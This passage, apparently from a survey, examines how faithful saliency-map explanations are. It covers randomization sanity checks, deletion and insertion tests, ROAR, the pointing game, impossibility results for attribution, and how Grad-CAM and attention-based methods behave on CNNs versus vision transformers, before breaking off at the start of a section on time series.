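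Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began. The shape and the absolute ranking persist because the method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero and bright ones almost always get a nonzero score, so a bright object on a dark background shows up even when the gradients are random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the same effect to this multiplication and found that conclusions from images did not carry over directly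 to text.

### Why some backward rules ignore the later layers

For guided backpropagation, there is a mathematical explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small CNN with random weights. Let $y$ be one patch of the picture, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_i$ the weight that connects this filter's response at the patch to the class score. Up to scaling, the guided map at that patch is

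$$s(y) = \sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i^{\top}y > 0\,]$$

The random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to the patch all lean towards $y$. When there are many of them, their sideways components cancel and the sum points along $y$. The guided map is therefore a copy of the picture for every class. A plain gradient uses $V_i$ in place of $\max(V_i,0)$. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the whole sum cancels to noise, which is what a faithful map of a random network should look like. With 3-by-3-pixel filters on a colour image, around a thousand filters are enough to copy the picture with an error below 0.1. The proof covers only random weights, and Nie and colleagues describe the trained case as more complicated, but their guided maps for a trained VGG-16 network barely changed from one class to another.

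Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in a popular variant of LRP. This variant passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit sends 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another class with all of it on the second:

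| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| After 1 layer | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| After 2 layers | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| After 5 layers | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

After five layers the two maps are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, long products of such matrices approach a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall scale or sign of the map. On VGG-16, this variant produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a photograph of both animals. Of the eight families of modified rules they examined, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance mix, avoided the problem. The basic LRP rule of the previous section also avoids it, because it keeps negative contributions.

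New variants still have this problem. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps that an LRP variant called SplitLRP produced before and after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more charitably, as showing the input information that the network used rather than scoring its importance. Even if that is right, the maps don't explain why the network answered "cat" and not "dog".

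### Objections to the test

A trained network and a random one may produce the same saliency map even if the method is not at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so both networks may respond to it. They built tasks where the correct maps for the two networks were known to differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both halves for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient also passed.

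This refutes the claim that guided maps don't depend on the model at all. It is weaker evidence that they depend on the later layers. The trained and untrained networks differed in every layer, so a method that uses only the early layers could also pass the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly when the weights were scrambled. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, these methods found the regions that mattered to the prediction much better than plain or integrated gradients did. They give two reasons for distrusting the scrambling test as a ranking:

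- Noise scores well. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, compares two pictures patch by patch and depends on how their values vary together. Two maps of pure noise don't vary together at all, so they get close to the best possible score while containing no information.
- Scrambling from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one after random reweighting. Strongly active regions therefore tend to stay important. In networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-34, scrambling one layer may hardly change the class scores, and a faithful map should then hardly change either.

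The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. When a photograph shows one object, a map that only outlines the object will do well in a test that blurs the outlined parts, whatever class the map is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues argue that such single-object data sets hide the fault. Their comparison of cat and dog maps also doesn't use a scrambled network, so neither of Binder's objections applies to it.

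Binder and colleagues recommend treating the test as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have any effect on the map, and researchers have mostly moved in that direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses it as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the full cascade but leaves out SSIM. Cosine similarity can also mislead. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a transformer's built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its counterpart from a fully randomised network, which suggests that the map fails the test. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. The maps (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9), for example, rank their parts in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

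### Deletion and insertion

The other main group of tests leaves the network alone and changes the picture. In the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with RISE, one removes pixels in the order of importance that the map gives and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop early. Insertion runs the other way, starting from an empty or blurred picture and restoring the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise early. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises either test in one number. With $p_k$ as the probability after $k$ of $n$ equal steps,

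$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A good map has a low area under the deletion curve and a high area under the insertion curve. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog", and one quarter of the picture contains the dog's head. If a map ranks the four quarters with the head first, deleting them in that order might produce the probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, with an area of 0.275. A map with the opposite ranking removes the head last and might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, with an area of 0.65. For insertion with the same filler, the first map would produce the second sequence in reverse and also score 0.65, which is the better score for insertion.

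Whoever runs the test must choose what replaces the removed pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value, because networks can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred picture, because the network might classify an oval piece of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out small regions sharply do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion, which is one reason RISE scores so well on insertion. A method's inventors can therefore make it look better by choosing the test that favours its maps.

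### Retraining on the masked images

A picture with some pixels greyed out resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's confidence may collapse for that reason alone, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures evidently still held most of the information, and the first network failed because it had never seen such pictures.

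ROAR (remove and retrain) computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. The better the map, the further the new network's accuracy should fall. The procedure is repeated at several levels of removal, with five networks trained at each level. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

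The drawback is that ROAR tests the map on a different network from the one it explains. If the original network recognises boats only by the water, a faithful map marks the water. A network retrained without the water can learn to use the hull instead, and accuracy may barely fall, so ROAR would give a correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of model and the redundancy of inputs, but argue that a sharp fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map.

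Song, Cha and Seo (2023) cast further doubt on ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed finished maps without using the network or the data, so the processing could not add any information about the network. ROAR scores often improved anyway, because blurry masks score better on the benchmark. They found the same pattern in ROAD, a successor that tries to replace the removed pixels with more natural-looking content.

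### The pointing game

Some tests compare the map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its single highest point lies inside the box, and the result is the share of hits, averaged over object categories. The energy-based version uses the whole map. For a map $L$ with no negative values, it is the proportion of the total that falls inside the box:

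$$\text{energy score} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

If a saliency map's values add up to 10 and the values inside the object's bounding box add up to 6, its energy score is 0.6. The map still fails the pointing game if its highest value is outside the box.

Both versions measure whether the map agrees with the object's position, not whether it is faithful to the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a map that correctly shows this loses points. Conversely, a map that always highlights the middle of the picture would do well on photographs with centred objects, although it makes no use of a network.

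### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the results of deletion and insertion tests depend on the tests' settings. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier, a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice, was right 57% of the time. They compared seven saliency methods under four ways of removing image patches. Three overwrite a patch with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer's attention skip the patch, so no filler is needed.

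The deletion areas below, where lower is better, come from methods that explain one class at a time. Gradient Attention Rollout adds class gradients to attention rollout, Grad-SAM weights attention maps by class gradients, and HiResCAM is a form of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
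| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method does clearly better than a random ranking. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so it presumably disrupted the classifier wherever it appeared. With attention masking, the best maps score 0.336, compared with 0.512 for random. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the type of masking, but these figures support only the narrower claim that masking affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. The same two methods lead in every column, and the gap between them is always well within the margin of error.

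A second setting did overturn a ranking. Attention rollout gives the same map for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues thought it unfair to compare it directly with methods whose maps are class-specific. They averaged the other methods' maps over all three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. It isn't clear that this comparison is fairer, since averaging may spoil a good map, and a doctor who asks about "malignant" wants an answer about that class. But the result suggests that part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from using class-specific maps.

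Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar overall scores but highlighted noticeably different regions in scans without a lesion, so the scores did not single out one map. The study covers one task and one mediocre classifier, so its ranking of methods may not hold for others.

### A limit on what attributions can reveal

For one family of methods, there is a mathematical limit on what a user can learn from the scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider questions about how a model's output changes when one input changes slightly, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score.

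Suppose a model uses only income, and integrated gradients compares a clerk's income of 800 with a baseline of 0. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 at no income to 0.4 at 800, and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 0.6 at an income of 600, then falls, passing 0.4 at 800. Income gets an attribution of 0.4 in both models, because attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. But a small raise would increase the clerk's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

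The theorem generalises this example under three conditions:

1. The method is complete, as integrated gradients is, and also linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs by averaging over combinations of them, also qualifies.
2. The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the question is about.
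3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Take any rule for answering the question from the attributions alone. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models where the output rises, and its sensitivity the lowest among all models where it falls. Then

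$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these attributions can beat that trade-off. The same limit applies to testing whether the output responds to an input at all, so an attribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores the input.

This is a worst-case result. It doesn't apply to someone who knows that the model is linear, and it doesn't cover Grad-CAM or attention rollout, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments with trained networks on eight data sets, the accuracy of SHAP and integrated gradients was close to chance. Plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was at about chance level.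 However, the image test treated single pixels as inputs, while people who read heatmaps usually look at whole regions.

Scoring inputs in groups may avoid part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for attributions that score groups of inputs together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend more direct checks. For a small enough change to an input, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. For a larger change, the user can change the input and run the model again. The clerk, for example, can enter a higher income and see the new decision.

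## What happens to saliency maps when the network architecture changes

Researchers developed and tested most older heatmap methods on CNNs. On a transformer, these methods may produce no map, which is easy to notice, or a map that looks normal but doesn't explain the prediction. The most direct evidence on both outcomes comes from the benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026.

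### Thirteen methods on eight networks

All eight networks classified the same 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that adds an exact outline of the object to each picture. The maps explain each network's own top prediction. ResNet-50 is a CNN and the other seven are transformers. ViT-B/16 is the standard vision transformer, in which every patch attends to every other. Later designs reduce computation by limiting this attention. Swin-B restricts it to small windows, PVT-v2 lets patches attend to a coarser, pooled copy of the picture, and MaxViT alternates between small blocks and a sparse grid that spans the picture. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention, and the two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, a formula that requires less computation.

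Eleven of the methods ran on every network. Nishankar and colleagues ranked them on each network by the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest point falls inside a box around the object. They then compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two networks give the same order and averages 0 for shuffled orders. The correlation averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

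Much of this disagreement comes from two methods, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Leaving them out of the published scores raises the average to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 to about 0.87. The nine remaining methods use only input gradients or the network's outputs, and they keep nearly the same order on these two different networks. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which use the last feature grid, drop from the top of the list to the bottom. This supports the complaint about model-specific methods better than the average of 0.35 does, because it shows which kind of method fails to carry over between architectures.

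The table compares Grad-CAM's scores with those of occlusion and VarGrad, neither of which uses the grid. VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the image. The energy score here is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's exact outline.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Occlusion, pointing game | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
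| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

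The perfect scores in the pointing game mean less than they seem to, because the boxes cover 59% of the picture on average and a random point would often land inside one. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest point always fell inside the box, but only about half of the map's total value fell on the object.

Even so, the table gives strong evidence that Grad-CAM does not fail on every transformer. On ViT-B/16, Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, its energy score is within 0.07 of its score on the CNN, and on MaxViT-S it is slightly higher. On ViT-B/16 it also beats the two methods built for transformers: AttnLRP, which scores 0.83 in the pointing game, and attention rollout, which scores 0.64 and is barely better than chance. Nishankar and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for vision transformers, except those with linear attention.

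Some of the other changes across networks may have little to do with the saliency methods. Plain gradient maps fall from 0.82 on ResNet-50 to between 0.58 and 0.65 on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. RISE, which uses nothing inside the network, also falls on these four, from 0.82 to between 0.68 and 0.73. The four networks may rely more on the object's surroundings, in which case a faithful map should score lower.

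### Why Grad-CAM misses the object on EfficientViT

The same doubt applies to the worst result in the table, Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM would be right to highlight the background if the network recognised objects by their backgrounds, but the other methods' results make this unlikely. On the same network and pictures, occlusion finds the object 88% of the time, LIME and integrated gradients 90%, and VarGrad 92%. Occlusion directly measures which covered region lowers the score most, so when it points to the object and Grad-CAM points elsewhere, Grad-CAM is probably wrong.

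Grad-CAM does have a grid to read on this network. EfficientViT ends in a seven-by-seven feature grid, the same size as Swin-B's, and the class score depends on it. The difference lies in what the cells contain. In ordinary attention, each patch computes its own set of weights over the other patches. Linear attention leaves out the softmax that produces those weights, which allows the network to add up the contents of all patches once and reuse the total. With $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ as vectors computed from patches $i$ and $j$, and $\varphi$ as a simple function such as ReLU, the output for patch $i$ is

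$$o_i = \frac{\varphi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j \varphi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top}}{\varphi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j \varphi(k_j)}$$

Neither sum depends on $i$, so every patch draws on the same two totals for the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this flattens the final grid. Over 20 images, they found that the standard deviation of feature strength across cells was 0.29 times the mean on EfficientViT, compared with 0.56 times on Swin.

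A nearly flat feature grid can still produce a sharp heatmap. Suppose one feature has strengths 10 and 11 in two cells, another has 11 and 10, and their Grad-CAM weights are 1 and −1. The weighted sums are −1 and 1, so after the ReLU only the second cell lights up. The map depends entirely on a small difference that may be unrelated to the object's location. The benchmark's concentration scores fit this explanation. Grad-CAM scores 0.75 on EfficientViT-B2, where its maps miss the object, compared with 0.60 on ResNet-50 and 0.46 on Swin-B, where they highlight it.

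The explanation is plausible but not well tested. Every patch in ViT-B/16 can also use information from the whole image, yet Grad-CAM finds the object in that model 93% of the time. Global mixing alone is therefore not a sufficient explanation, and 20 images from two designs do not establish that flatness is the deciding factor.

Nishankar and colleagues also warn that their networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of size. They claim only the direction of the failures, not their exact magnitude. The two EfficientViT networks, for example, share an architecture but differ by 0.15 in Grad-CAM's pointing score. The researchers ran methods that involve randomness with a single seed, which is a weakness for VarGrad and RISE but not for Grad-CAM, which is deterministic. A more important limitation for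 Grad-CAM is that they used each network's standard layer and did not search for a better one. An earlier layer of EfficientViT might work, but a user could not tell from the map that they should try one.

### Grad-CAM++ fails on different networks

Grad-CAM++ shows that a small change to a formula can move the failure to a different architecture. It scores the same as Grad-CAM on Swin-B but only 0.49 on ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM scores 0.93. Where Grad-CAM simply averages the gradients over a feature grid, Grad-CAM++ first gives every cell its own coefficient:

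$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{D^{(2)}_{ij}}{2D^{(2)}_{ij} + \sum_{a,b}A_{ab}\,D^{(3)}_{ij}}$$

Here $D^{(2)}_{ij}$ and $D^{(3)}_{ij}$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to cell $(i,j)$, and $A_{ab}$ are the feature strengths. When the second derivative is 1, the coefficient is 0.5 if the sum in the denominator is 0, 10 if the sum is −1.9, and −10 if it is −2.1. A tiny change in the picture can therefore flip the sign of a large coefficient. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens when every patch influences the class score through the same softmax, because many terms of different sign can then nearly cancel in the denominator. With attention in local windows, fewer terms interact and the denominator stays away from zero.

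Their stability measurements are consistent with this account. They changed 100 pictures slightly and measured how much the maps changed, with lower scores meaning more stable maps. On Swin-B, the median score was 0.18 for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On ViT-B/16, the median was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, which scored 523 on its worst picture. On MaxViT-S, which also mixes information across the whole picture, Grad-CAM++ returned a constant, useless map for 78 of the 100 pictures.

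Grad-CAM's average instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main run but 0.27 in the 100-picture run, which used a simpler implementation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this sevenfold difference to the software and the choice of layer.

These tests concern the position and stability of the maps. The benchmark provides little evidence about their faithfulness. Faithfulness correlation, one of its two faithfulness scores, measures whether removing parts of a picture with higher total importance lowers the class score more. All its averages were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test could not distinguish the methods (p = 0.57). The other score gave contradictory results, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

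### Why two transformer methods run on only one transformer

Attention rollout and AttnLRP have no scores on six of the seven transformers. None of the six has the class token that rollout needs, and in most of them the attention matrices can't be multiplied together either. In PVT-v2, for instance, 3,136 patches may attend to a pooled copy with 49 cells, which gives a matrix of 3,136 rows and 49 columns that can't be multiplied by another of the same shape. Swin has separate small matrices for its windows, and linear attention never computes a matrix of weights between patches.

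AttnLRP has no scores on these six because its software lacks rules for their kinds of attention. Unlike the lack of a class token, this gap can be filled by writing new rules. *HiLRP* (2026), which appeared a month after the benchmark, aims to supply rules for newer designs. It identifies steps that earlier versions omit, including merging neighbouring patches between stages, shifting windows and computing the denominator in linear attention. If these rules work, LRP will cover most current vision transformers, but designs that introduce other new steps will need further rules.

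### Reading the network's own decision path

The benchmark shows where methods fail but gives no general principle for predicting failure. Jia and colleagues proposed one in May 2026. Their native-readout hypothesis is that a map is more faithful the more closely its method reads the operations the network uses to reach its decision. Attention rollout reads the matrices that route information to a transformer's class token, so it should do well on a standard vision transformer. Grad-CAM reconstructs importance indirectly from gradients and should suit any network that ends in a spatial grid, whether or not it is a CNN.

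The test used maps of silicon wafers that mark which chips on each wafer failed. The task is to sort these 64-by-64-pixel maps into nine classes, such as a ring of defects near the edge. The models were two CNNs, a small standard vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) and a small Swin, each trained with three random seeds. Deletion meant setting pixels to zero, a natural choice because zero already means "no wafer" in these maps. Lower deletion scores are better.

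| Network | Its own method | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 |

ViT-Tiny was the weakest classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 80% compared with 90% for the CNNs, but its maps had by far the best score. The ranking of map scores was the same for every seed and on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so the difference in accuracy does not seem to explain the gap in scores.

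Swin is a transformer that ends in a spatial grid, so it can help show which of these two features affects Grad-CAM. If being a transformer were the problem, Grad-CAM should fail on Swin as it supposedly does on ViT. But Swin's score of 0.432 is much closer to the CNNs' scores than to ViT-Tiny's 0.211, as expected if the grid is what matters. The 2026 benchmark results are consistent with this, since Grad-CAM placed its highest point inside the object's box on every picture for Swin-B.

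In the wafer study, however, resembling the CNNs was not evidence of a good map, because Grad-CAM did no better on them than a random ranking of pixels, even though it was designed for CNNs. On the models from one seed, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 for ResNet-18 and 0.544 for DenseNet-121, against 0.498 and 0.508 for the random ranking (lower is better). On Swin it was only slightly better than random, at 0.440 against 0.475. The likely reason is that a map with four cells can hardly pick out a scratch. Swin's final grid was two by two cells, and the usual designs of both CNNs would also reduce a 64-pixel picture to about that size. Rollout had 256 patches to work with, so its score of 0.211 may differ from the others because its map was finer as well as because it followed the model more closely.

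Jia and colleagues tried to separate the two by also applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, keeping the 256 patches. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random ranking at 0.480, and they concluded that rollout itself was responsible for the advantage. This control is probably flawed. They took the gradients at the last encoder layer, and their sample map is blank, which they describe as expected for a network that is not a CNN. Grad-CAM is always blank at the final patch tokens of such a network. A blank map ranks the patches arbitrarily, so it would score about the same as random even if Grad-CAM worked well one step earlier.

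Other evidence suggests that it does. Nishankar and colleagues took the gradients at the input to the last block and found the object 93% of the time. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM on a vision transformer clearly beat a random ranking under three of the four ways of removing patches. The wafer study's other control is more convincing. It used only the last layer's attention to the class token and scored 0.367, substantially worse than rollout, which combines all twelve layers.

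### What RISE and blurring did to the ranking

When Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four networks, every deletion score fell to about 0.1. They infer that the gap came from the methods and not from what the networks had learned. The inference is reasonable, and it counts against trusting a heatmap just because its method is standard for the architecture. The result also limits the hypothesis, since RISE reads nothing inside the network and beats every method that does. They accept this and describe native readout as a principle of compatibility between networks and methods, not as a guarantee of the best map. However, RISE had an advantage here because it builds its maps by setting parts of the picture to zero, as the deletion test also does.

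The ranking changed when Jia and colleagues blurred the highlighted pixels instead of zeroing them, using one trained copy of each network. ResNet-18's Grad-CAM now scored best at 0.559, followed by DenseNet-121 at 0.681, ViT-Tiny at 0.693 and Swin at 0.700. ViT-Tiny had scored 0.221 with zeros on the same wafers. According to Jia and colleagues, blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves a smudge that the network can still recognise, so a map that marks the cluster precisely scores badly.

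That probably makes zeroing the better test for wafers. But the blurred result still matters, because it shows that rollout's large lead over Grad-CAM holds for only one way of removing evidence. On a second data set, of photographs of manufactured goods, the order also reversed with zeroing, where Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 scored 0.413 and rollout on ViT-Tiny scored 0.770. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and the task was different, so architecture is only one possible cause. Swin again behaved like the CNNs in one respect, as Grad-CAM scored better than RISE on Swin and both CNNs, whereas RISE scored better than rollout on ViT-Tiny. The hypothesis therefore has decent support as a guide to which methods suit which networks, but much less as a prediction of how faithful their maps will be.

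### Repairs for vision transformers

Researchers have developed many methods specifically for vision transformers. Most start from attention, because it is available at every layer, and try to correct two weaknesses of rollout: it gives the same map for every class, and it lets noisy layers affect the result.

Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, do this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient that reaches it. For layer $l$, with attention matrix $A_h$ for each attention head $h$, the map is

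$$M^{(l)} = \sum_h w_h\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_h^{(l)} \odot \nabla A_h^{(l)}\big)$$

The weight $w_h$ is larger for heads with larger gradients. A patch gets a high value only if the network attends to it and the prediction is sensitive to that attention. The method adds the layers' maps instead of multiplying them, and leaves out early layers up to a cutoff that the researchers choose by testing on separate images.

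FocusViT had a higher faithfulness correlation than Grad-CAM, rollout and an LRP variant on five sets of photographs. On flowers, FocusViT scored 0.0350 and Grad-CAM 0.0293. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, they scored 0.1558 and 0.0087. The 2026 benchmark could not separate the methods using this score, which varied by more than 0.2 from picture to picture. If the spread is similar here, it would take thousands of pictures to establish the difference on flowers. The difference on Caltech-101 is much larger and harder to dismiss, but both scores are far below the maximum of 1.

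*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) provides better evidence of a repair. Its method follows each attention head through the layers separately and keeps only the values well above that head's average. This filtering step comes from an earlier method for CNNs, so at least one idea carried over. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class-specific version had a deletion score of 0.282 (lower is better), compared with 0.315 for AttnLRP, 0.345 for rollout and 0.414 for Grad-CAM. On SALICON, a set of scenes with several objects, the new method scored 0.321, only slightly better than Grad-CAM and rollout (both 0.324) and worse than AttnLRP (0.312). AttnLRP also did best in a related test on ImageNet.

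Even a small change of architecture can disrupt these specialised methods. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) compared them on three standard vision transformers that differ in size, patch size and training. GenAtt, which had been the leading method for such networks, did worse than Grad-CAM on the largest of them, EVA Large. ALTI-Rollout was worse than random on ViT Base but competitive on EVA Large. Part of the problem was repeated multiplication across layers. If a patch's share is 0.3 at each of 12 layers, the product is about 0.0000005, and the final map is almost entirely zeros. Another method, GlobEnc, had this problem on EVA Large but not on ViT Base.

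Their remedy is to compute a separate map from each layer in the second half of the network to the output, then add the maps together. Combined with DecompX, a method from language research, it gave the best results on nearly all tests across the three networks, the exception being insertion on EVA Large. Because it can be added to an existing method without requiring a particular one, it is more portable than most repairs. New repairs continue to appear, such as *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026), which also combines attention maps and gradients from every layer.

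### Whether a repair answers the objection

In one sense, these repairs clearly resolve the complaint that heatmap methods are tied to one type of network. Grad-CAM works on ViT-B/16 once the user applies it one step earlier, which takes a line of code. The need to choose the right layer is a weak reason to call a method ungeneralisable, since users of CNNs have to choose one as well. The underlying ideas, such as weighting internal features by their gradients, have also carried over to several designs developed after Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM.

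In another sense, the repairs confirm the complaint. Ali and colleagues, Ayyar and colleagues, and Mehri and colleagues tested their methods only on standard vision transformers, and methods that start from full attention matrices cannot run unchanged on EfficientViT, where repair is most needed. Specialists also need time to adapt a method. The AttnLRP software still had no rules for Swin, which dates from 2021, when Nishankar and colleagues ran their benchmark in 2026. Every adapted method also needs new tests, because the original's good score on a CNN is not evidence that the adaptation works.

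The second point seems to matter more for anyone who relies on a heatmap, because a repair only helps people who use the network it was made for and know they need it. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM runs without an error and returns a sharp map, so users get no warning that its peak is usually in a different place from the one occlusion finds. Running occlusion on a few pictures would be enough to reveal the disagreement.

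## What happens to saliency maps when the kind of data changes

Heatmaps suit photographs largely because of the properties of photographs rather than those of neural networks. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, so high scores tend to form a shape that a viewer can name, such as an ear or a wheel. A grey or black patch also removes most of what it covers, which gives occlusion and integrated gradients a roughly neutral baseline. Heartbeats, X-rays, sentences and loan applications each lack at least one of these properties. Most saliency formulas still return scores for them, but users may no longer be able to answer their questions with those scores.

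### Time series

A hospital monitor that records 50 measurements every hour produces a grid with one row per measurement and one column per hour. The grid looks like an image, but only its columns have a meaningful order. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) point out in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* that swapping the rows for blood pressure and heart rate changes nothing, whereas swapping two rows of pixels damages a photograph.

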